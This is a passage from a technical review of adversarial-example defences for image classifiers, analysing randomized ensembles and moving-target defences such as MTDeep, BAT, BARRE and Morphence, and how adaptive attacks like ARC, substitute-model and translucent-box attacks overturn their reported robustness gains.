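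Gao and colleagues write that an attacker can often work out a hidden transformation from queries and then average over it offline, unless the range of transformations changes over time. Replacing a model pool is one such change, but it helps only if examples prepared on the old models or on imitations fail on the new ones. In Amich and Eshete's tests with SPSA, most examples failed after a replacement on MNIST, but most still worked on CIFAR-10.

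## When choosing a classifier at random can help

Even an attacker who knows every model in a pool can't know which one the defence will draw next. Theorists have worked out how much this uncertainty helps by modelling the defence as a game. The defender fixes the probability of using each classifier. The attacker, who knows the classifiers and their probabilities, picks one perturbation within the budget for each image. The defender then draws a classifier. The score is the chance that this classifier labels the image correctly, averaged over all images. A set of classifiers with fixed probabilities is called a mixture, or a randomised ensemble.

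### The smallest example

Suppose an attacker can fool classifier A on every image and classifier B on every image, but never both with the same perturbation. Each classifier alone has 0% accuracy under attack. If the defender picks between them with equal probability for each query, the attacker has to choose which one to target and fails half the time, so the mixture has 50% accuracy. Unequal probabilities are worse for the defender. With a 70/30 split, the attacker targets the more likely classifier, and accuracy is 30%.

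Two small classifiers, A and B, show how choosing at random can help. Each takes two inputs, and the attacker adds $\delta_1$ to the first and $\delta_2$ to the second, with an L2 budget of 1. On a given image, A's score is $0.8-\delta_1$ and B's is $0.8-\delta_2$, and a classifier is right when its score is positive. To fool both, the attacker would need $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ to each be above 0.8. That change would have an L2 length of more than 1.13, which is over the budget, so the attacker can fool either classifier on this image but not both with the same change.

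Real adversarial examples often transfer, so assuming that no perturbation fools both classifiers favours the defence. If a share $t$ of images has a perturbation that fools both, the coin toss scores $(1-t)/2$, which is 5% at $t=0.9$. Transfer rates, such as those measured among Morphence's students, give only a lower bound on $t$, because an example made on A may fail to fool B even when some other perturbation would have fooled both.

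If any perturbation fools at most one of $n$ classifiers, choosing among them with equal probability scores $1-1/n$, which is 75% for four classifiers and 90% for ten. If a share $t$ of images has a perturbation that fools all of them, the score drops to $(1-t)(1-1/n)$. With $t=0.9$, ten classifiers score 9%, only four points more than two classifiers.

### Classifiers that are not equally robust

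Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, solved the two-classifier game completely. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the accuracies of A and B against the best attack, and let $s$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once. A fair coin toss then scores

$$\tfrac12\,(a_A+a_B+s).$$

Choosing at random beats the better classifier used alone exactly when $s>|a_A-a_B|$. Otherwise the defender does best by always using the better one. The result holds for any two classifiers, any data and any closed and bounded set of perturbations.

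The condition is hard to meet when one classifier is much weaker than the other. Suppose A keeps 50% accuracy under attack and B, an undefended network, keeps none. Mixing in B would then help only if $s$ exceeded 50%, which it can't, because the attacker can fool A on only 50% of images.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to mixtures of any size, including infinite ones. It defines a "matching penny gap" for each image, named after a children's coin-guessing game. The gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool individually, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single perturbation can fool at once. The mixture's accuracy equals the average accuracy of its members plus the average gap. A mixture therefore never does worse than its members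 do on average, but it beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the best member's accuracy and the average accuracy.

The gap can be zero even when the classifiers differ. The near-identical classifier in the first section, whose scores were all 0.05 higher, has a decision boundary parallel to the original's. Any perturbation that fools the one that is harder to fool also fools the other, so choosing between them at random is no better than using the harder one alone. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an infinite family of linear classifiers surrounding a single data point. The attacker can fool any one of them but no two with the same perturbation, and the mixture scores 100%.

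### MTDeep

Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, played the game with real networks. MTDeep draws one network from a small set for each query, and its designers chose the probabilities by solving a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the kind that EI-MTD later used. The user is an attacker with probability $q$ and an ordinary customer otherwise, and an attacker responds with the most damaging attack on a known list. If $x_n$ is the probability of using network $n$, $c_n$ its clean accuracy and $e_{n,u}$ the percentage of images on which attack $u$ fools it, the defender solves

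$$\max_x\ (1-q)\sum_n x_n c_n + q\,\min_u \sum_n x_n\,(100-e_{n,u}).$$

For MNIST, the set consisted of a convolutional network (CNN), a simpler multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). The three attacks on the list were all FGSM with a budget of 0.3, each aimed at one of the networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and its last two rows are weighted averages of the rows above them.

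| Network used | No attack | FGSM made on the CNN | FGSM made on the MLP | FGSM made on the HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1 | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| MLP | 98.3 | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| HRNN | 98.7 | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Equal random choice | 98.7 | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 |
| MTDeep's choice for $q=1$ | 98.8 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

When every user is an attacker, MTDeep uses the CNN 27.4% of the time, the MLP 6.1% and the HRNN 66.5%. These odds make the three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. Worst-case accuracy is 29%, compared with 12% for the best single network and about 25% when each network is equally likely to be chosen. When no user is an attacker, MTDeep always uses the CNN.

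Sengupta and colleagues tested six well-known ImageNet networks against a list of six universal perturbations, each a single fixed change that makes one network misclassify most images. Choosing a network at random gave a worst-case accuracy of 42%, against 22% for the best single network.

The gain nearly vanished on MNIST once the networks had undergone adversarial training and the attacks included C&W. Choosing each network with equal probability then gave an error rate of about 23%, worse than the CNN's 20% on its own. Based on the published accuracies, the best probabilities would lower the error to about 16%. But the C&W figures come from only 20 images, so a single image changes the result by five percentage points, more than the four-point improvement over the CNN.

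Sengupta and colleagues also proposed a measure of how well a set of networks suits this kind of defence. They call it differential immunity. If attack $u$ fools the worst-affected network on $H_u$ per cent of images and the least affected on $L_u$ per cent, differential immunity is

$$\min_u\ \frac{H_u-L_u+1}{H_u+1}.$$

Differential immunity is close to 1 if every attack that is highly effective against one network has almost no effect on some other network in the set. The MNIST set scored 0.29, because FGSM examples made on the CNN fooled even the least affected network 64% of the time. The MTDeep paper reports 0.34 for ImageNet, though its published fooling rates give about 0.40. It identifies low differential immunity as the main limit on MTDeep's robustness and describes building networks with more of it as an open problem.

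Differential immunity depends only on the most and the least affected network. With ten networks and ten attacks, if each attack always fools one network and never the other nine, differential immunity is 1 and choosing a network uniformly at random scores 90%. If each attack fools every network except one, and the exception is different for each attack, differential immunity is still 1, but the random choice scores 10%.

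The fixed list is a more serious weakness. Sengupta and colleagues claim security only against known attacks, and every attack on their lists targets a single network. Suppose the list for the three linear classifiers in the previous section held only the three FGSM attacks made against individual classifiers. Differential immunity would be a perfect 1, and choosing among the classifiers with equal probability would score 67%. The true score was zero, because one perturbation fooled all three. Song and colleagues raised the same objection to MTDeep.

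### A theorem in favour of randomness

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, dropped the fixed list and let the attacker choose any perturbation within the budget. They first asked whether the game has an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change, when neither side uses chance. Under their assumptions it has none. Whichever fixed classifier the defender deploys, the best attack on it gives the defender a reason to switch to another. (*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later showed that approximate equilibria always exist if both sides may choose at random.)

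They then proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does strictly better. To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on the original classifier and adds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack. In their illustration, the attacker can flip 8 data points when the defender uses the ordinary classifier, and 7 after adversarial training. With a 50/50 mixture, 2 of the original 8 attacks always work, while the other 6 and 3 new ones work half the time, for an average of 6.5 flipped points.

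The theorem assumes that there are only two classes, that both can occur anywhere in the input space, and that the attacker doesn't randomise. The attacker is also penalised, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, for each input changed or for the distance it moves, and the quantity that improves is the error rate minus this penalty. In the main version, which penalises each changed input, the second classifier's probability must be below both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, so it must shrink towards zero as $\lambda$ does. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in the usual test, where attacks within the budget carry no penalty.

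Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It trains one network adversarially, makes adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the defence used the first network for 80% of queries and the second for 20%. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, this mixture had an accuracy of 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for an undefended network. On CIFAR-100, the mixture's accuracy was 40% and the adversarially trained network's was 26%.

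This was a serious evaluation by the critics' standards. The attack was adaptive, and because there were only two networks, chosen with known probabilities, Pinot and colleagues could compute the average loss exactly instead of estimating it by sampling, as EOT does.

Even so, the mixture's true accuracy under attack must be lower than 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that BAT's second network has no robustness of its own. PGD fooled the first network on 58% of images. On those images, an attacker can target the first network and leave the defence with at most the 20% chance of drawing the second. On the other 42%, the attacker can target the second network and leave at most the 80% chance of drawing the first. The mixture's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.58 × 20% + 0.42 × 80% ≈ 45%.

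### Why averaging the loss can fail

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) had already traced the overestimate to the averaging. Their explanation applies to the two-input classifiers A and B, where the loss is the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, averaged over both classifiers.

| Change to the input | A's score | B's score | Average loss | Accuracy of the coin toss |
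|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.371 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.585 | 50% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.648 | 100% |

PGD on the average loss moves along the diagonal and stops at the change in the last row. That change has the highest average loss of any within the budget, but it fools neither classifier, because averaging makes the attack compromise between the two when it needs to target one. An evaluator would report 100% accuracy under attack when the true figure is 50%. Averaging the scores instead of the losses would give the same result.

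More computation doesn't fix this. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD with ten random restarts and kept the result with the highest loss, the measured accuracy of a BAT mixture on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.95%.

Their own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works through the classifiers one at a time.

1. Start from the unchanged image and take the classifier with the highest probability.
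2. Treat it as locally linear, and find the direction to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Combine that direction with the change found so far, leaning far enough towards the boundary to fool this classifier if a single step can reach it.
4. Keep the new change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise.
5. Go on to the next classifier, and repeat the whole cycle for a set number of steps.

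In the two-input example, ARC fools A first and immediately finds the 50%. For two-class linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC finds a damaging perturbation whenever one exists, though not necessarily the worst one. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee, and neither does ARC on neural networks.

The table shows how ARC affected the accuracy of BAT mixtures of two networks. Accuracies are in per cent, under an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

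| Dataset | Adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT mixture, PGD on the average loss | BAT mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under ARC, the mixture's apparent gain of 11 to 15 points turned into a loss of 2 to 5. The comparison is slightly unfair to the mixture, because ARC may be a stronger attack than PGD, which was used on the single network. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also ran ARC on mixtures with different probabilities of choosing each network, and accuracy was always highest when the defence used only the adversarially trained network.

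PGD on the average loss had put the best split between the two classifiers near 90/10. The two-classifier theorem could have given earlier reason to doubt this result. Against the best attack, a 90/10 split can never be the only optimum, because either choosing between the classifiers with equal probability or always using the better one does at least as well.

Another test in the 2022 paper bears directly on the kind of reasoning used in MTDeep. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three CIFAR-10 networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes networks vulnerable in different ways. Each network had about 87% accuracy on examples made against the others and 0% on examples made against itself. If the attacker could choose only from those three sets of examples, picking a network at random with equal probability would give about 58% accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, PGD on the average loss reduced the mixture's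 accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. Low transfer between the networks was therefore little indication of how many images had a perturbation that fooled several of them.

Attacks stronger than ARC are probably possible. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers*, Gnecco-Heredia (2023) set out two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, showed that existing attacks lack at least one, and proposed the "lattice climber" attack as a remedy. This attack again has guarantees only for linear classifiers with two classes.

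### The gain that survives

In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed BARRE, a method for training mixtures. It starts with an adversarially trained network and trains each new one on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including the new network itself. This prevents any network from ending up defenceless, which happened to BAT's second network. They compared BARRE with random choice among networks that had each been adversarially trained separately. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, under ARC with a budget of 8/255.

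| Architecture | One adversarially trained network | Random choice, separately trained | Random choice, BARRE | Networks in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 | 5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 | 4 |

Choosing a classifier at random adds 3 to 5 points, and most of that gain comes from having several robust networks to draw from. A stronger attack on mixtures could shrink these gains, since ARC's figures are also upper bounds.

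They are also far below the theoretical ceiling. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that no choice of probabilities can bring the mixture's error rate under attack below the smallest value of $r_k/k$, where $r_k$ is the error rate under attack of the $k$-th most robust member. Four ResNet-18 networks as robust as the single one in the table could in principle reach 87% accuracy under attack. BARRE reached 52%, so most perturbations that fool one member can evidently be adjusted to fool others.

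### When a deterministic classifier does as well

In the example where any perturbation fools at most one of $n$ classifiers, a random choice scores $1-1/n$. With three or more classifiers, a majority vote scores 100%, because the others always outvote the fooled one. More generally, suppose there are two classes and the attacker can always fool $k$ of the $n$ members but no more. The random choice then scores $1-k/n$. The vote scores 100% if $k$ is less than half of $n$ and 0% if it is more than half, so choosing at random is better than voting when the attacker can fool most of the members but not all of them.

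*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) uses the same effect to remove the randomness from a defence. Its method fixes a set of random draws in advance and takes their majority vote on every input. With enough draws, the error rate under attack is, with high probability, closely tied to that of the randomised original. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of options available to the attacker.

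Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved a stronger result for two classes. Any randomised classifier outputs "yes" on input $x$ with some probability $h(x)$. Each threshold between 0 and 1 defines a deterministic classifier that outputs "yes" when $h(x)$ exceeds the threshold. The randomised classifier's error rate under attack is at least the average of the deterministic classifiers' error rates, so at least one of them has an error rate as low or lower. For a mixture of networks, these deterministic classifiers are weighted votes.

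In the smallest example there are two such votes. One answers "yes" if either A or B does. An attacker can never make it miss a true "yes", because no perturbation fools both classifiers, but can always turn a true "no" into a "yes". The other vote requires both to say "yes" and fails the opposite way. If 60% of images are "yes", the first vote scores 60% under attack, which beats the coin toss. (So would a classifier that ignored the image and always answered "yes", although it would lose 40% of clean images.)

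However, the winning vote may lie outside the family of classifiers the defender started with. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four data points in which no linear classifier has an error rate under attack below 1/3, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers has an error rate of 1/4. Randomising doesn't help if the family contains the "either" and "both" combinations of any two of its members, but linear classifiers don't meet this condition. Voting also requires running every member on every query, while a random choice requires running only one. With four networks, BARRE came within 0.1 points of MRBoost, a deterministic ensemble method that averages its members' outputs, using a quarter of the computation.

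The two-class theorem doesn't extend to three or more classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. With three images of different classes, an attacker might be able to turn any two into the same picture but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture a single label, so it can protect only one of the three images and scores 1/3. A randomised classifier can pick each of the two original labels half the time, which gives every image at least an even chance of being classified correctly and a score of 1/2.

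In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) identified three structural conditions that data made up of separate points must satisfy before randomness can improve on the best deterministic classifier. They also constructed several distributions where randomness lowers the error rate significantly.

All of these cases require images of different classes that lie within twice the budget of each other. If no such pair exists, a perfectly robust deterministic classifier exists in principle. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, two images would have to differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value of every pixel, and photographs of different things seldom do. The gains that Dbouk and Shanbhag measured on CIFAR-10 therefore probably arise because today's trained networks fall short of the best possible classifier, and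 a better fixed network could match those gains.

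## Whether the attack was made for the defence or for the undefended model

A gain over an undefended baseline is the difference between two accuracies, and it is a fair measure of the defence only if the attacker had an equal chance against both systems. Most of Morphence's published gains don't meet this condition. For FGSM, PGD and C&W, Amich and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the base model, which is also their undefended baseline. The attacks therefore targeted the baseline directly, using its own gradients, but had to transfer to Morphence, which answers queries with different networks, its students. Neither Morphence paper reports an attack that used the students' gradients.

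An attack transferred from another model usually does less damage than one made directly against the target, even when the target has no defence. Some of each reported gain may therefore come from testing the defence with an attack made for a different model, and how much depends on the attack.

### Why C&W favours a pool of models

C&W examples with a confidence κ near zero only barely fool the network they were made on. That narrow margin is enough against the base model, but it makes the examples much less effective against other networks. On MNIST, the original Morphence scored 97.75% under C&W but only 71.43% under FGSM, a much cruder attack.

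Adversarial training could also explain Morphence's high score, since half of its MNIST students were trained that way. Amich and colleagues ruled this out with pools of four students and p = 0, meaning no student was trained on adversarial examples. Accuracy under C&W still rose from 0% to about 91% on MNIST, and from about 1% to about 42% on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM on MNIST, it rose only from 9.98% to about 18%.

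They present these results as evidence that the moving target itself adds robustness, but the pool scored 91% because the attacker had prepared the examples on a fifth network. The four students were ordinary networks, and an attacker who ran C&W directly on any one of them would very probably have succeeded on nearly every image, as on the base model. An attacker could also choose FGSM, so the pool's accuracy against the best attack within the budget is at most about 18%.

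These figures also give a rough transfer rate from the base model to the pool. On MNIST, the C&W examples fooled the base model every time, and about 9% of them transferred to the pool. On CIFAR-10, about 58% transferred, although the pool would probably have got some of those images wrong without an attack. For FGSM on MNIST, the base model mislabelled 90% of the examples and the pool about 82%, so between 80% and 91% of the examples that fooled the base model must have transferred.

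On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the C&W attack, although it should make a pool harder to attack. In the main experiment, raising the number of adversarially trained students from eight to nine reduced accuracy under C&W by about 4 points and clean accuracy by about 2. This may be because C&W examples made on another network stay close to the clean images, so a student's clean accuracy matters more than its robustness.

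An earlier defence, region-based classification, had a similar weakness. As Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) describe in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, it adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the answers. Its designers, Cao and Gong, used 10,000 copies of each MNIST image and found that the defence withstood C&W at low confidence, but a slight increase in the confidence parameter κ defeated it. The Morphence papers neither state κ nor vary it. Repeating the test at several values would have been an obvious check, because Carlini and Wagner had found that nearly all their examples transferred between two MNIST networks at a κ of about 20.

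### What Morphence's transfer rates measure

Amich and colleagues attribute Morphence's C&W gains to low transfer between models. Written out, their average transferability rate for a pool of $n$ students is

$$\mathrm{ATR}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{N_{i\to j}}{N_i},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool student $i$, and $N_{i\to j}$ is the number of those that also fool student $j$. Suppose 100 examples fool student A, 60 fool student B and 50 fool both. The rate from A to B is 50%, the rate from B to A is 83%, and the average is 67%.

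Amich and colleagues chose FGSM and SPSA for this test because they considered these attacks to transfer well, so there is no published transfer rate for C&W. The low transfer of C&W examples is therefore inferred from the accuracy figures it is supposed to explain. The inference is probably correct, but they did not measure C&W transfer separately.

The published rates also describe transfer between students, whereas the main results depend on transfer from the base model to the students. Student-to-student rates matter more for an attacker who has obtained one of the deployed networks.

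On CIFAR-10, Amich and Eshete varied the noise added to the base model's weights, and accuracy under FGSM and SPSA rose whenever the transfer rate fell. Both accuracies were lowest at a noise scale of 0.03, where transfer was highest. On MNIST, however, more noise reduced transfer but also reduced accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, presumably because it damaged the students.

### Giving the attacker the same handicap against both systems

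A more closely matched comparison uses transferred examples against both the defence and the undefended network. Amich and Eshete made this comparison with Copycat substitute models, which an attacker can train from the target's labels without seeing its probabilities.

The table gives the percentage accuracy on adversarial examples made using a substitute model, followed by the gain in percentage points. The last column shows the gain from the main comparison, where the attacker made all the examples using the base model.

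| Attack and dataset | Undefended | Morphence | Gain | Gain in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, MNIST | 97.04 | 98.82 | 1.78 | 97.75 |
| C&W, CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 51.36 | 58.12 | 6.76 | 43.25 |
| C&W, CIFAR-10, p = 9 | 51.36 | 55.03 | 3.67 | 39.66 |
| FGSM, MNIST | 40.33 | 74.06 | 33.73 | 61.45 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 16.95 | 39.75 | 22.80 | 16.46 |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10, p = 9 | 16.95 | 40.81 | 23.86 | 18.80 |

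Nearly all of the C&W gain disappears. The undefended network's own scores show where it came from. On MNIST, the main gain splits into

$$97.75-0.00=(97.75-97.04)+(97.04-0.00)=0.71+97.04 .$$

An undefended network gains 97.04 points when the attack is made for a different model, which leaves 0.71 points attributable to Morphence. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network gains 50.11 points this way, and Morphence's share is −6.86 points because the undefended network did better under transferred C&W examples (51.36%) than Morphence did (44.50% with p = 8). This split is approximate because the transferred examples came from different models. Morphence's students derive from the base model, so they may resemble it more closely than the undefended network resembled its substitute.

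The small gain on MNIST is little evidence against Morphence because the attack was too weak to show much either way. The undefended network still scored 97.04% under attack, so no defence could have gained more than 2.96 points, and Morphence gained 60% of that. CIFAR-10 is a better test because the attack lowered the undefended network's accuracy by about 32 points from its clean level. Morphence with p = 8 recovered about a fifth of that loss.

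The same explanation doesn't fit the FGSM gains, which remain large on MNIST and grow on CIFAR-10 when the examples come from a substitute. Adversarial training is a more likely cause. Under the same FGSM attack through a substitute, the fixed, adversarially trained network scored 72.75% on MNIST and 39.26% on CIFAR-10, within two points of Morphence.

Amich and Eshete don't say whether they trained a separate substitute model for each system. If they trained one substitute on Morphence's predictions and used it against both, the undefended network faced an attack made for Morphence. The undefended network's measured accuracy would then be too high, and Morphence's gain too low. They also don't say how many labels the attacker collected, or whether Morphence's model pool expired during the collection.

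### Nine other defences under the same kind of attack

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) used substitute models to test nine defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. None of the nine replaces its models over time, but two transform images at random and three combine several models.

The main attack is called the adaptive black-box attack. The attacker has some or all of the training images and replaces their original labels with the labels the defence outputs. A substitute model trained on these new labels should imitate the defence, including its mistakes. The attacker then makes adversarial examples on the substitute using one of six methods, including FGSM, PGD and C&W. The L∞ perturbation limit was 0.05 (about 13/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST.

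For each defence, the improvement is

$$A=D-V,$$

where $D$ is the defence's accuracy under the attack and $V$ is the undefended network's accuracy under the same attack. Mahmood and colleagues describe $A$ as a percentage increase, but the formula gives a difference in percentage points. A rise from 40% to 50% counts as 10, although it is a relative increase of 25%. Because the attacker goes through a substitute in both cases, this comparison avoids the mismatch in Morphence's main tables.

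On each dataset, seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 points, whichever method the attacker used. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a small improvement can mean that the attack was weak. Mahmood and colleagues note that a defence can't gain much if the undefended network already scores 99% under attack. MIM, a version of iterated FGSM with momentum, was their most effective method against the undefended networks, so it gave the defences the most room to improve.

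Buffer Zones (BUZz) was the only defence to pass the threshold on both datasets. It sends the image through several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation, and flags the image as adversarial unless they all agree. The version with eight classifiers gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 under untargeted MIM but lost about 17 points of clean accuracy. A flagged image also comes back without a class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the substitute. The Odds are Odd, another defence that flags images, gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 2 on average on Fashion-MNIST. BaRT passed the threshold on Fashion-MNIST, where the version with six transformations lost about 15 points of clean accuracy.

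The ADP result is the most relevant to model pools. ADP trains the members of an ensemble to make different predictions, which should reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between them. Its accuracy under the adaptive attack was slightly below the undefended network's on CIFAR-10 and almost the same on Fashion-MNIST.

Mahmood and colleagues also measured how much the attacker gained by imitating the defence. For comparison, they trained a substitute on the original labels without querying the defence, and kept the images, the substitute's architecture and the attack method the same. On Fashion-MNIST, learning from the defence's answers raised the attack's success rate by 20% or more for seven of the nine defences. The gain was smaller against BaRT and most versions of BUZz, and there was none against BUZz with eight classifiers. An evaluator who used only the substitute trained on the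 original labels would therefore have overstated the robustness of most of these defences.

Replacing the pool limits how many labels an attacker can collect from it. A Morphence pool that expires after 1,000 queries could label only 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This is a reasonable argument for fast replacement, but it depends on old labels being of little use against new pools. On CIFAR-10, about 79% of the SPSA examples that had fooled one Morphence pool still fooled later ones, so labels from earlier pools probably remain useful too.

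### Attacks that reached Morphence itself

SPSA is the only attack in Morphence's main tables for which the attacker queried Morphence itself, so both accuracies in that row come from direct attacks. However, the SPSA settings were too weak to break even the undefended networks.

The defence may also have moved very little during the SPSA attack. Each attack could take up to 2,560 queries per image. If pools were replaced after every 1,000 queries, an attack of that length would have used two pools and part of a third, and the five prepared pools would have run out before the attacker finished the second image. Since each pool instead served 1,000 test images, the limit apparently counted images rather than queries. If so, the pool stayed the same throughout each attack. Even a pool that did change would need tests other than query-based attacks such as SPSA, which Mahmood and colleagues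 left out of their study because small amounts of randomness can be enough to disrupt them.

No attack in the Morphence-2.0 paper specifically targeted the detector that sends unusual images to the adversarially trained students. The SPSA queries passed through the detector, but the attack's objective had no term for evading it. The FGSM, PGD and C&W examples were generated on the base model, which has no detector. The detection rates were therefore measured on attacks that did not try to evade detection.

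An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the search. If $M$ is the detector's distance score and $\tau$ its threshold, the attacker could look for the change within the budget that minimises

$$-L(f(x+\delta),y)+c\,\max\big(0,\;M(x+\delta)-\tau\big).$$

Lowering the first term makes the classifier more wrong. The second term penalises images that the detector would flag, and $c$ sets its weight. The detector computes its score with a neural network followed by a distance formula, so an attacker can obtain gradients through it. MagNet, another defence with detectors, did well against attackers who didn't know about it, but Ge and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner defeated it by adding a similar term for evading its detectors.

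Some C&W examples may already have passed the Morphence-2.0 detector by accident. On MNIST, accuracy under C&W fell from 97.75% in the original version to 92.28% in Morphence-2.0 with the detector's threshold at the 95th percentile. At the stricter 90th percentile, it was 96.41%. Amich and colleagues describe where the detector sent FGSM and PGD examples but give no such figures for C&W. The 92.28% is close to the 91% that the pool without adversarial training scored, as one would expect if the detector had sent most of the C&W examples to ordinary students.

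### An attack on the recipe

Ge and colleagues propose what they call a translucent-box attack to test defences whose training procedure is public but whose exact parameters are secret.

1. Train many surrogate models with the same procedure, architecture and kind of data as the target.
2. Search for a change that fools several surrogates at once.
3. Try the result on other surrogates, held back for validation, and submit it only if it fools a chosen share of them.

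Ge and colleagues found that these precautions made examples much more likely to transfer than the usual attack through a surrogate.

The method would work on Morphence as well as on fMTD. Morphence's white-box tests give the attacker the base model, so an attacker could follow the published steps to build their own pools and search for input changes that fool most of them. Replacing the pool would give little protection against this attack, because each new pool comes from the same procedure. Neither Morphence paper reports a test of this attack.

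### Ares: following whichever model answers

Ahmed and colleagues attacked a moving-target defence directly. Ares, their software framework, treats attack and defence as a game played in rounds. In each round, the defence draws one model at random from its pool, and the attacker takes one PGD step using that model's gradient. The attacker wins when the defence mislabels an image that every model in the pool originally classified correctly. The game stops after 20 rounds. Ahmed and colleagues ran 100 games on CIFAR-10 for each pool, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255.

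The table gives the average number of rounds before the attacker won. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, and the ranges cover pools with different combinations of architectures.

| Models in the pool | Rounds |
|---|---|
| One ordinary ResNet-18 | 2.28 ± 0.24 |
| Two ordinary networks | 3.34 to 3.58 |
| Three ordinary networks | 4.64 ± 0.70 |
| One ordinary and one adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 5.66 ± 0.68 |
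| Two ordinary networks and one adversarially trained | 5.40 to 5.68 |
| One ordinary network and two adversarially trained | 6.76 to 6.88 |
| One adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 8.44 ± 0.89 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 9.28 to 9.46 |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 9.72 ± 0.86 |

Drawing from three ordinary networks instead of using one ResNet-18 delayed the attacker by about 2.4 rounds. Adversarially training that single ResNet-18 delayed the attacker by about 6.2 rounds. Adding two more adversarially trained networks delayed the attacker by a further 1.3 rounds, barely more than the margin of error on the difference. Mixing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one was worse than using the adversarially trained one alone, because the ordinary network was usually the first to fail.

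These averages leave out the games that the attacker lost, which can distort comparisons. Suppose one defence fails in round 5 of all 100 games, while another fails in round 4 of ten games and survives the other 90. The second defence is far better, but it has the lower average, 4 rounds instead of 5.

The omission probably matters most for the adversarially trained networks. In a separate test with ten steps of PGD, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 still correctly classified about 62% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. A 20-round game against this one network is much the same attack with ten more steps, so the attacker should lose a good share of the games. Yet Ahmed and colleagues write that the attacker won most of the time against adversarially trained networks and, in their conclusion, that the attacker always won. They don't report the number of wins for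 each pool, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

Ahmed and colleagues think the attack works because different networks have similar gradients. If the models in a pool all point in roughly the same direction, a step computed on one will also help against the others. They tested this with cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2}.$$

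The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For pools of a ResNet-18 and a VGG11, the average similarity over a game was between 0.91 and 0.96 when the attacker won and 0.84 to 0.89 when the defence survived. The range was about the same whether the networks had ordinary or adversarial training.

This evidence is thinner than the high values suggest. Each test used a single image, and it is unclear exactly what the researchers compared. The paper's text refers to the gradients of the two networks, but the caption of its results table refers to the total change from the original image. Total changes would look similar even if the latest gradients had nothing in common, because they share all the earlier steps. For example, suppose the accumulated change is three times as long as the next step, and the two networks propose next steps that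 are perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine similarity of the two totals would be

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2+1^2}=0.9 .$$

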